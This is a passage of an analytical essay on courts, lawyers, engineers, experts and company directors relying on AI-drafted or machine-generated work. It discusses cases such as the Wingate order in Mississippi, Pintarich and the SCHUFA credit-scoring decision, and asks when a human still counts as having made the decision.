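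If that's true, the arbitrator decided the result himself and delegated the search for support. He would still have failed the parties. He couldn't have been persuaded by cases that don't exist, so the reasons he gave the care centre weren't his own, and he couldn't have defended them if asked. That seems enough to annul the award, since nothing else in it supported the legal conclusion. But Quebec courts can't annul an award for an error of law alone, so Sheehan needed to find a procedural fault, and delegation was one. If an arbitrator had misremembered five cases on his own, his award might have stood.

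Sheehan added that not every award with wrong references or AI-drafted text should be annulled. A court should consider the nature of the breach, whether it damaged the integrity of the proceedings, and how it affected the award. An invented case in a footnote on a side issue would probably not justify annulment.

He and the Chubut high court drew nearly opposite conclusions from the secrecy of deliberation. In Chubut, secrecy protects the judge from questions about what he consulted. In Quebec, an arbitrator who has begun deliberating may not discuss the pending issues with outsiders, which counts against asking a chatbot about them. Secrecy can support both conclusions because it is meant both to let decision-makers think freely and to keep other people from influencing them.

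Still, the Chubut standard might have led to the same result in Quebec. A court that reviews only the stated reasons can reject reasons that rest on invented cases without finding out who or what invented them. According to an article in Perfil by a lawyer, Azcurra Cattaneo, and an engineer, Santos, the appeal court in Azul, Argentina, this year annulled a family court's ruling that was based on false citations.

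### The clerk's draft in Mississippi

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order against a new state law. The law, H.B. 1193, bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities and restricts teaching about "divisive concepts". Teachers, parents, students and activists had argued that it violated their constitutional rights.

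The order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't in the complaint. It quoted words that weren't in the law and cited declarations from people who didn't exist or had never appeared in the case. It also said the law had already ended several programmes, which were apparently fictitious too.

The state's lawyers asked for corrections, and Wingate replaced the order. *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* (Smith, 2025) reported that Wingate declined to say how the errors had got there and ruled that he had no obligation to do so. He described them as "clerical". Later in August he issued a preliminary injunction, which incorporated the corrected order and would block parts of the law until a trial.

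Judge Wingate explained himself only in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley had asked about his use of AI. In a letter quoted in Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025), he wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesize public information from the court file. Someone then put the resulting early draft on the docket, the court's official record, without the usual review. Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

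By this account, he didn't rely on a chatbot, but if he hadn't read the draft, an order in his name blocked a state law before any judge had approved its text. He may well have decided by then that the plaintiffs should win, but he hadn't judged the facts that the order gave as his basis for that result. The equivalent in the café case would be the officer telling her assistant "refuse it" and the assistant posting a letter about a different street before she saw it.

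The clerk's conduct is easier to criticize, but the clerk didn't make the decision. Wingate's practice was to put drafts through several levels of review before docketing, but by his account this one was docketed without that review.

An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research, and that an order he drafted himself cited two cases that don't exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Wingate's clerk delegated drafting to an AI tool, but this judge delegated research, so a rule that restricted only AI drafting would not have applied to him.

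### Two objections in one ruling

Mississippi appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports that before the hearing, the judges told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another trial judge should take over, "especially in light of the use of AI". *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 31 August 2026, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision. It also came out that Wingate's corrected order still cited a non-existent case about the school board in Norfolk, Virginia.

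On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion made two objections, which press coverage of AI has tended not to distinguish clearly.

Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a commentary on a partisan website, quotes the opinion at length. One of Smith's objections concerned the fabrications. He called the trial court's proceedings "a botch job" and complained of "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Wingate had claimed that the false material had no bearing on his reasoning. Smith objected that Wingate had never explained why the first order contained so much irrelevant material, or why the order was still justified without it.

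The other objection was that Wingate had got the law wrong. The plaintiffs wanted to block parts of the statute before anyone had enforced them. Under the Supreme Court's *Moody* decision, a court in such a case must first work out what the law covers, and the challengers win only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI*, quotes Smith's complaint that Wingate had dismissed this framework as a formality. Wingate had treated it as satisfied because the plaintiffs listed programmes and books that they thought were "arguably on the chopping block".

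According to the Star-Herald, the state's lawyer asked the court to vacate the injunction because of the faulty legal analysis, and separately cited the use of AI as one reason to give the case to another judge.

The legal objection could have defeated the injunction even if Wingate had written every word himself. The fabrications better explain the change of judge. Dechert quotes the court's finding that "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings", and an observer might well question it after two orders containing fabrications and a refusal to explain them.

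But the opinion gives the same reason for vacating the injunction and reassigning the case: the "extraordinarily grave errors by the district court." It therefore doesn't settle whether an order with sound legal reasoning and an AI-invented citation would have survived, or whether the case would have been taken from Wingate over his legal analysis alone.

Smith also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, apparently to satisfy a policy agenda. The jibe combines two nearly opposite accusations, since a judge who bends the law towards a result he wants is exercising judgment, though badly, while one who leaves the reasoning to a program isn't exercising it. Smith didn't say which he believed, and he may not have needed to, because a new judge would solve either problem.

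His question about the irrelevant material was more useful. When a decision-maker removes the false facts and reaches the same result, those facts may never have mattered, or he may have settled on the result and no facts would have changed it. Suppose the officer refuses the café permit because of two complaints, learns that both are invented, and sends the same refusal without them an hour later. The width of the pavement may have been reason enough to refuse all along, but the café owner is entitled to hear the officer explain that.

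In *Bright*, by contrast, the Third Circuit sent the case back to the judge who had adopted the opinion the lawyers had written, so that he could think it through himself. The Fifth Circuit evidently no longer trusted Wingate to do that.

The third judge on the panel, Haynes, concurred only in the opinion's last paragraph and wanted the statute examined more fully when the case went back. The plaintiffs hadn't drafted the order, but the result was a serious loss for them because parts of the law could now take effect unless they obtained a rehearing. They did gain a narrower reading of the law, as the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports. The Fifth Circuit said the law doesn't forbid teaching about civil rights or Martin Luther King.

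### Suing a judge for using AI

These challenges were all aimed at a decision, but T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer with a family case in Nevada, sued the judge herself. He claimed that Judge Mari Parlade had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence" to rule on his case. A federal court dismissed his claim on 12 August 2026 in *Phillips v. Parlade*.

American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The two exceptions are acts that aren't judicial in nature and acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Phillips argued that both applied. If a machine had made the whole decision without any human thought, he said, then issuing it wasn't a judicial act, and a judge who had delegated all of her decision-making had no jurisdiction left to exercise.

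The court applied a standard test, set out in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026). The factors are whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is plainly a normal judicial function, and this one concerned Phillips's own case. Phillips cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

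Each part of the test concerns the kind of act and its setting, not whether the judge thought about the matter, so even total reliance on AI couldn't affect immunity. The test is deliberately limited in this way. If immunity depended on how much thought a judge had given a case, any losing party could sue by alleging that the judge had given it none, and the judge would have to defend her deliberations in court to get the claim dismissed. A judge who signed a clerk's draft without reading it would also be open to such suits.

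The court therefore decided only whether Phillips could sue the judge, not whether a judge may let AI decide a case or whether such a decision would survive an appeal. It also didn't find that Parlade had used AI. It assumed the allegation was true and held that Phillips would lose anyway. Berman comments that no fact in the decision supports the allegation.

Phillips was also a poor candidate to bring a test case. A year earlier, a magistrate judge had counted at least ten federal cases he had filed over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, none of them successful. In her *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 2025), she told him to explain why the court shouldn't declare him a vexatious litigant.

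### What court rules let AI draft

Court rules on AI mostly agree that a person must decide, but they differ on how much of the text a machine may write and on what the person must then do. Chubut's high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, issued the *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which the Esquel appeal judges quote at length. The high court later held that breaking these rules doesn't by itself void a decision.

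| Rules | What AI may write | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Chubut's courts | Drafts, summaries and ideas | Check all output before using it, protect personal data and make the final decision |
| New York's courts | Help with drafting and editing, using approved tools; the policy calls general-purpose programs unsuitable for legal writing | Keep authorship and control, and take sole responsibility for the content |
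| Judge Wingate's chambers, since the 2025 errors | The new checks cover every draft, with or without AI | A second clerk reviews each draft before the judge gets it, and staff attach printouts of all cited cases |

Chubut's rules are close to the New York formula, which lets a judge delegate drafting but not judgment. The robbery case shows that the line between the two can be unclear. Section IV was drafting, which the rules allow AI to do, but it also resolved a dispute about the two most important pieces of evidence, and the rules forbid delegating decisions. If the judge had already chosen the answer and the reasons for it, the rules would probably have let him have a program write them up. If he had chosen only the answer, the program would have supplied the reasons, and it is unclear under the rules whether that counts as drafting or deciding.

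Azcurra Cattaneo and Santos would settle this by forbidding judges to delegate either the decision or its reasoning. Under their proposal, a judge could still use a program to correct the language of section IV, but not to work out why the objections failed. This is a better line than one between drafting and deciding, because a losing party appeals against the reasons. It would be no easier to enforce, since outsiders can't tell whether a judge used AI to polish her own reasons or to supply them.

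Other Argentine courts have mostly allowed AI for narrower tasks. The same article reports that Córdoba's highest court has regulated an AI search tool for case law and requires two rounds of human review. In September 2026 the national Supreme Court approved an agreement to introduce a tool that removes names from rulings, with people checking the results. Buenos Aires Province has opened a consultation on rules that would ban delegating decisions to AI.

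Wingate's new checks are the most concrete of the three sets in the table. They would very likely have caught the non-existent Norfolk case, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. They would help much less with a real case that the draft had left out, or with the failure to follow *Moody*. They also place another clerk between the judge and the raw draft, which should remove many errors but might also make the judge more comfortable not reading closely.

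The checks also target the kind of evidence these cases depended on. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without a glaring problem such as an invented case. If tools stop inventing cases, or chambers get better at removing them, a judge could adopt all of a chatbot's reasoning without leaving any sign for a losing party to find.

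Disclosure is the obvious alternative, and Azcurra Cattaneo and Santos want courts to note in each case how they used AI. A statement that "the court used AI" would tell the losing party very little. It would help more if the judge said which sections the tool worked on, what she gave it, and whether she had reached her conclusion before using it. A judge could still lie to hide her reliance on AI, but that is riskier than keeping quiet.

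Judges will be more willing to disclose that they used AI if doing so doesn't get their decisions annulled. Under the Esquel appeal court's approach, a judge who admitted to using AI on a disputed point would invite a challenge unless she could show exactly how she had used it. The high court's rule lets her be frank, because using a tool isn't in itself a reason to annul. But it doesn't require her to record anything, and most judges probably won't volunteer the information.

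## What must a professional check before signing work prepared by others or by AI?

Nobody can sue an American judge for issuing a ruling without thinking about it, as T. Matthew Phillips learned in Nevada. But courts can fine a lawyer, deny an expert witness their fee or make a company director pay for the company's losses, and an engineer can lose their licence. Perhaps for that reason, these professions have worked out in some detail what a person must do before signing somebody else's work.

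Some rules require only a proper check at the end. The professional may accept a finished document from anyone, or from a chatbot, as long as they examine it well enough to take responsibility for it. Other rules require the professional to have directed the work as it was being done. Under those rules, someone who starts from a complete AI draft may already be in breach, even if the draft is flawless.

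### What a lawyer vouches for

In US federal courts, a lawyer has to sign every brief. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as reproduced by Justia, a lawyer who signs a paper, files it or later argues from it vouches for it to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule applies no matter who wrote the paper, even if a student, a retired colleague or a chatbot wrote all of it.

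The signer has to make the inquiry himself, though. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer named LeFlore had signed papers that broke the rule, and the trial court split the penalty between him and his firm. Marvel defended the split by citing partnership law, which makes all the partners liable for what one of them does with authority. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The rule then let courts penalize "the person who signed", the client or both, and the Court found it hard to believe that such a careful list included firms without naming them. It also reasoned that a lawyer who signs a paper vouches that he has applied his own judgment to it, so he can't leave it to a partner or a trusted subordinate to decide that the paper is sound.

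In *Business Guides* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a client who signs a court paper also has a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for its truth and reasonableness. The Court left open whether an agent's signature counts as the company's own, even though a company can only sign through agents.

A 1993 amendment reversed part of *Pavelic*, and courts now normally hold the firm responsible as well as the lawyer who signed. The law firm blog post *An Illinois Court Responds to Hallucinated Cases*, from HeplerBroom, mentions a bankruptcy lawyer who admitted using ChatGPT for at least part of his argument and not checking the citations before filing. Both he and his firm had to pay a fine. Sharing the penalty gives a firm a reason to supervise its lawyers, but it still can't make the inquiry for them.

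### More than checking citations

The American Bar Association issued its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. According to Today's General Counsel's *ABA Issues First Ethics Opinion on Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2024), lawyers must understand what the tools can and can't do, and must independently verify their output before relying on it. The opinion also says that lawyers may not rely on AI alone for tasks that need their personal judgment, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim.

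Lawyers have mostly got into trouble over the easiest check, which is whether the citations exist. In *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, a lawyer conceded that two citations in his brief did not exist. One came with a quotation about which side has to show that requested information is relevant. The quotation sounds like routine legal writing, so nothing in it would make a reader stop.

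In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in England dealt with two cases of invented citations together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that don't exist. In the other, a solicitor had taken legal research from his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities were invented. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for legal research. It held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and that the duty is the same when somebody else did the research.

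In *Do not delegate the thinking*, Hinkley, an Alberta judge who has seen lawyers file briefs with invented cases, holds the signing lawyer responsible for everything in a brief, whether the research came from a database, a summer student or ChatGPT. But he expects lawyers to check a chatbot's work more than a student's, because a student who can't find a case will say so, while a chatbot may invent one. When a student finds nothing, the lawyer learns that the argument may be weak, and an invented case hides that warning.

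Hinkley calls for checking that every cited case exists and supports the point it is cited for. A paralegal could do much of this checking, but deciding whether to make the argument at all is harder to delegate.

Suppose the café owner goes to court over her refused permit, and a chatbot drafts a brief arguing that the council had no power to issue its two-metre guidance. Every case in the brief is real and supports the point. But her best hope of getting the permit is the exception for quiet streets in the same guidance, so the brief attacks the document she most needs. A lawyer who checked only the citations, and not whether the brief should be filed, would miss this.

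Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, write that users of an AI tool must be able to notice when the AI has made a choice that matters, and must know enough to judge whether to accept it. In a legal text, such a choice can be as small as writing "will" instead of "shall". The researchers interviewed 22 legal professionals, 20 of whom already used commercial AI assistants, and showed them prototypes built around these needs. One prototype fades the less important words of a document instead of summarizing it, so a reader can skim the dark text and still see what the tool has faded.

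Hinkley worries more about people who have no lawyer. They have no professional duty to check what a chatbot tells them and no training to help them do it. But Rule 11 also covers people who represent themselves in US federal courts, so they have a legal duty to check and are answerable for citing an invented case, even though they lack the training to spot one.

### Banning the draft instead of checking it

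Some American judges regulate how lawyers produce briefs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *From Judge Michael J. Newman (S.D. Ohio) on Use of AI* (2023) quotes an Ohio judge's order banning the use of AI to prepare any filing in his cases. The order still allows searches with Westlaw or Google, and its penalties include dismissal of the lawsuit. According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, the federal judges of western North Carolina have required lawyers to certify with every brief that they did not use AI in preparing it.

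Under a ban like Newman's, even a brief with no errors breaks the rules if AI helped write it. To enforce the ban, he doesn't have to find an error or ask how carefully anyone checked. But he treats a lawyer who spent a day testing an AI draft the same as one who never read it. The exception for search engines has also become harder to apply, since they now often put an AI-written answer above the results.

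Other judges see less need for special rules. Law360 reports that Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his AI order after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. A standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, treats AI as a subject on which people mainly need a reminder to follow existing rules. That seems right for written briefs, because Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry and a lawyer with a draft usually has time to make one.

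### Answers read from a phone

In November 2026 Tom Applewhite, a lawyer, appeared at a hearing in East St. Louis, Illinois, for a man who was suing his former employer, U.S. Steel. The man said the company had failed to accommodate his disability and retaliated against him. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel noticed that almost every time she asked a question, Applewhite typed on his phone and then read out an answer.

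The lawyer admitted that he was using AI. IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* reports that he called it a closed system drawing on a decade of case records, and said he had prepared extensively, including the night before, so that it would give accurate information. The judge told him "to argue the case himself", but he apparently carried on. In her order of 30 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*, she wrote that there was "no sign that he paused to assess" whether the answers were accurate or whether the arguments served his client.

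The judge did not sanction Applewhite, and she found no evidence of invented citations in his written filings. U.S. Steel won the case for reasons she said were unrelated to the AI. But she changed her guidelines so that no lawyer or self-represented litigant may use AI while presenting an argument or during a trial. She also added a footnote asking any AI agent that reads the order to remind its users that courts generally disapprove. Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that Applewhite maintained he had used AI responsibly. He has also argued that it can help employees take on companies with far greater resources.

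A lawyer with a draft brief can sleep on it, look up the cases and cut a weak argument before signing. At a hearing, the lawyer adopts each sentence by saying it. Someone who reads an answer aloud as it appears on the screen has almost no chance to reject it, however good their judgment is. Even the Australian minister had more time, with 43 minutes for his two visas. Rule 11 doesn't solve this problem, because it covers later argument from a signed paper but not new points first raised at the hearing.

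Even careful preparation the night before can't cover everything, because judges often ask about things nobody wrote down. Suppose a café owner has applied for eight tables, and the judge asks her lawyer, "Would three tables be enough for your client?" Agreeing too quickly may give up the other five, while a quick refusal may annoy a judge who was looking for a compromise. The lawyer has to weigh, on the spot, what the owner could live with and how the judge seems to be leaning.

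Rosenstengel's broader reasons were that ChatGPT, Claude and other AI agents are not licensed attorneys and lack the "embodied human knowledge and experience" that legal judgment requires. The licence argument would also rule out paralegals and law students, who regularly draft briefs without one. She may be right about embodied knowledge, but the objection to Applewhite's conduct doesn't depend on it. Even if the phone's answers had been better than any lawyer's, he would have been repeating them without deciding whether they helped his client.

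Her ban also covers more than the conduct she criticized. She objected that Applewhite was "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court, and contrasted this with merely using it to search the record faster. The new rule seems to forbid both. A lawyer who asks a closed system for the page where a witness mentioned a ladder gets the kind of help that an assistant at the same table could give by passing a note. The broad rule is easier to enforce, since a judge can see a phone but not what is on it. However, it is harder on people without a lawyer, who may have nobody beside them to help.

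### The expert the court chose

A judge who doubts a brief can look up the cases it cites. She has much more trouble checking a medical expert's opinion on whether a surgeon made a mistake, since she asked for that opinion because she couldn't form one herself.

German courts usually appoint such experts themselves. Section 407a of the German Code of Civil Procedure forbids the expert to pass the assignment to anyone else, so the expert must perform it personally, as the engraver must. Experts may use helpers, but they must name them and state how much each one did, unless the help was minor. A professor could have a colleague examine the X-rays, as long as the professor discloses this in the report and reaches the conclusion personally. Naming the helpers lets the parties ask the right person how a measurement was made.

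The section refers to help from another "person", so it isn't obvious that an expert has to name a chatbot. Even so, in a 2025 case the regional court in Darmstadt refused to pay any fee for an expert's report that AI had largely written. Refusing the fee suits the duty, because the court had ordered one particular expert's opinion, and a text from elsewhere isn't that opinion even if everything in it is correct. If the expert had examined the evidence, reached a view and openly used AI to tidy the wording, the court would have had much less reason to refuse payment.

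### The engineer's seal

Licensing rules generally let American engineers put their seal on plans only if they had "responsible charge" of the work, meaning direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics similarly forbids engineers to sign any plan "not prepared under their direction and control". An engineer who seals a stranger's finished plan commits misconduct, even after checking the plan and correctly finding it sound.

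This matters because a finished plan doesn't show how its assumptions were chosen. Suppose the café owner wants a raised wooden deck for her tables, and the designer assumes it will carry 20 seated customers. An engineer who receives only the drawing can recalculate every beam and find it strong enough for 20. But in July the town holds a parade, and 60 people will stand on the deck to watch it. An engineer who had directed the work from the start would have been there when the designer chose the number 20, and could have questioned it.

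A legal brief can have the same gap, as with the missing exception for quiet streets. But the other side's lawyer will read the brief and look for its weaknesses, while the engineer's omission may go unnoticed until the deck fails with someone on it.

The society's ethics board applied the rule to AI in case 24-2. An engineer had used AI to draft a technical report and to produce design plans for the same client. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but only glanced over the plans, and the client found that the plans had wrong dimensions and were missing safety features. The board faulted the engineer for failing to keep responsible charge of the plans, but did not consider using AI unethical in itself.

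The board tolerated the AI-drafted report, which suggests that an engineer can direct work without writing it. Directing a plan would presumably mean choosing the loads and materials, telling the tool what the site requires, and examining the calculations before the drawing is finished. Typing "design a deck for a café" and then checking the result is closer to sealing a stranger's plan. It is unclear how much direction is enough, and a tool that produces the whole plan at once gives the engineer few chances to intervene.

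### What directors may take on trust

Company directors often decide on advice from people who know far more than they do, so they cannot realistically redo or direct the work. *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) compares how two legal systems deal with this. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees. Directors may also rely on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence.

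German law requires more. The leading case is the Federal Court of Justice's 2011 ruling on a company called ISION. Its executive board had issued new shares using a method that courts later declared illegal. A member of the supervisory board, which oversees the executives, had suggested the method, and his law firm was helping to carry it out. The executives said that they had relied on him in good faith. The court rejected this defence and held that a board bears the risk of misunderstanding the law, even if none of its members is a lawyer. They can rely on advice only if

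- the adviser is independent and qualified on the question,
- they give the adviser full information, and
- they check for themselves whether the advice is plausible.

According to Langenbucher, this last check means comparing the advice with their own market knowledge, experience and possibly intuition.

It is unclear whether directors could rely on an AI system in the same way. They can judge a human adviser by qualifications and career. For an AI system, they could ask how often it has been right on similar questions, which might be better evidence than a diploma. Those questions would need to be close to their own, since a system that handles leases well may be poor on share issues. The wording of Delaware's statute is also a problem, because it protects reliance on officers, employees, committees and "any other person", which may not include an AI system.

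An AI system might be more independent than the supervisory board member in ISION, who was in effect vouching for his own idea, because it earns no fee from the deal. But if the executives ask it to explain why their plan is legal, it will probably do so without questioning whether the plan is legal. And if the same system designed the plan, asking it for a second opinion isn't much better than asking the supervisory board member.

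Directors can easily give an AI system the whole file, even if it has more pages than most advisers would have time to read. But they lose the adviser who would call back to ask for the shareholder agreement that nobody thought to send. Some AI systems also request missing documents, but directors who get a confident answer and no questions can't safely assume the file was complete.

Langenbucher thinks the plausibility check is the main difficulty. She imagines a board that wants to predict the share price when its company goes public. The older method estimates the price from comparable companies' return on equity, so the directors can see the inputs and debate them. An AI system might find that the chief executive's looks matter, or the number of coffee shops around the stock exchange. If a director suspects that the data are biased, she can question a human expert about this and ask for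 the causes behind the prediction. An opaque system may not let her find out. A more transparent one will list its variables and their weights, but the list won't help if the variables look sensible and the mistake is somewhere else.

She concludes that AI fits neither of the law's existing models. Directors can use a calculator or a spreadsheet without questioning it, as long as it meets the usual standard, and they can question an expert. They need to question an AI system too, but in her view there is no real conversation, "even if large language models might make you think so".

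A director who gets a legal memo from a chatbot can ask it which statute it relied on, then read the statute or show it to a lawyer. But the chatbot's explanation is another output she has to check, and it may not describe how the chatbot reached its first answer.

Boards can't avoid the problem by refusing to use AI. Langenbucher expects it to predict much better than older statistical methods in many cases, so a board that ignored it might be neglecting a tool that becomes standard. She would make directors' duties depend partly on how much of the core of a decision they hand over. If a board treats the chance of error as a known risk and puts a price on it, it can invest in an antibiotic that an AI system has suggested without understanding the prediction, and the decision is clearly its own.

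Langenbucher is less sure about filling a vacant seat on the board. Suppose the board members feel uneasy about the candidate the AI suggests, but appoint her because they believe it judges people better than they do. Langenbucher asks whether the decision would still be theirs. They could have rejected the candidate, and believing that the system is usually right gives them some reason to follow it. But that would have justified any candidate it suggested, so they have no reason for choosing this person in particular that they could defend to the shareholders.

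### Where control has to begin

The professions differ less on whether someone else may do the work than on when the responsible person has to get involved.

| Who answers for the work | What they must control | Can they start from a finished AI draft? |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer filing a brief | The final check | Yes, unless the judge forbids it |
| A German company director | The choice of adviser, the information given and the final check | Only as advice, and they must be able to test it |
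| An American engineer | The work throughout | Probably not, unless they directed how the tool produced it |
| A German court's expert | The opinion itself, with helpers named | No |
| A lawyer answering a judge | Each answer as they give it | No, and Rosenstengel forbids AI altogether |

Only the lawyer filing a brief can leave all the checking until the end. Directors must choose the adviser and supply the facts before the advice arrives, but they don't supervise the adviser's work. The engineer and the court's expert must have control of the work from the start.

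The rules probably differ because some work is checked more closely than other work before anyone relies on it. A brief goes to an opponent who wants to find its faults and a judge who can look up its sources. Nobody is paid to look for faults in the plan for the café's deck, and a court that needs an expert can't easily tell a good report from one that is only plausible, so the rules require the professional to take part earlier in that kind of work.

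If that is right, the lighter rule for briefs shouldn't extend to a lawyer's private advice to a client. No opponent will read it, and the client came to a lawyer because she couldn't judge the matter herself. A lawyer who lets a chatbot write that advice is in much the same position as the engineer with a stranger's plan, and should ask the client questions before there is a draft to check.

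## When does a machine's output count as the decision itself?

A lawyer adopts a draft by signing it, and an engineer by sealing it. But government offices and companies also send out computer-generated letters and scores that nobody has read. The person who receives one will usually take it for a decision. Two courts have had to rule on whether it was one. An Australian court held that a letter announcing a result was not a decision, while an EU court held that a number alone was.

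### A letter the officer hadn't read

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and the request went to an officer named Celantano. On 8 December, after the two had discussed it, the office sent Pintarich a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter stated that the office would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, and that this sum included interest up to that date. Pintarich's bank lent him money on the basis of the letter, and he paid on time.

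In 2016 the office told Pintarich that it would cancel only a small part of the interest. He argued that it had already cancelled nearly all of it in the letter and couldn't decide again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to work out what had happened on 8 December. Celantano had keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system had produced the text and sent it. Celantano couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He had meant only to give Pintarich more time to pay the tax, and hadn't yet considered the interest. He also thought, wrongly, that he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel more than $75,000.

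So Celantano had judged a different question from the one answered in the letter. Nobody had made a judgment about the interest, and he hadn't delegated that judgment to the machine, because a template can't make one.

All three judges thought the letter naturally read as an offer to settle the whole debt. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against Pintarich because they thought a decision to cancel the interest required both a conclusion on his request and an outward act. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) describes these as a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had reached a conclusion on his request.

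The majority accepted that this might look unfair and might make official letters less dependable, but said that the facts were quite unusual and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter didn't reflect a real conclusion. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal, which it thought had too little chance of success.

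### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have allowed the appeal. He would ask whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. The officer, Celantano, was doing his ordinary job and had authority to cancel the interest. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking. A court's order is still a decision even if it doesn't say what the judge intended, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting slips.

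Kerr's strongest point is that the majority's test depends on evidence from the agency's own side. Pintarich had the letter, but only Celantano, the agency's officer, could say what he had been thinking. In the 1936 *Morgan* case, the U.S. Supreme Court wouldn't accept as conclusive an official's claim that he had considered the evidence. Celantano testified that he had *not* considered something, which helped his employer. Kerr objected that an agency shouldn't be able to disown a letter by pointing to a gap between its officer's thoughts and the letter's text.

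The office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision because of the mistake. Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat an invalid decision as having no effect and decide again. Kerr noted that the office had chosen not to argue this. That argument would have described what happened better, because the dispute would then have been about how serious the mistake was rather than whether a letter that a bank had relied on was a decision. Pintarich also tried to argue, for the first time on appeal, that the letter was a contract, or that the office couldn't go back on a statement he had relied on. All three judges refused to let him.

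The majority's test can help or hurt the person who receives the letter. If the council's system sends the café owner a refusal before the licensing officer has reached a view, her application is still open. If the system instead sends her a permit and she buys tables, the council may be able to claim that it never granted one.

The ruling doesn't cover an officer who signs whatever the system produces. Unlike Celantano, she intends the letter to go out and to count. A court could treat that intention as a conclusion, even though she never considered the tables. It would then have to ask whether her decision was valid, not whether she had made one, as the Australian judges did with the minister who spent 43 minutes on two visas.

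Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare. Australian departments were already using automated systems for bulk decisions, and one statute on business names expressly let computer programs make decisions. Where no statute allows this, the majority's test puts the status of a fully automated decision in doubt, because no person reaches a conclusion. The majority conceded that their general description of a decision might not suit every legal issue.

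### The score that decided a loan

EU data protection law, by contrast, assumes that a machine's output can be a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article would have nothing to regulate if every decision needed a human mental process.

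SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the resulting scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

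In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where lenders draw "strongly" on it. The court thus rejected the defence an assistant would give, that he prepared the file and somebody else decided. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the credit agency SCHUFA plainly calculated the score by machine. As for the effect, a German court in Wiesbaden had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

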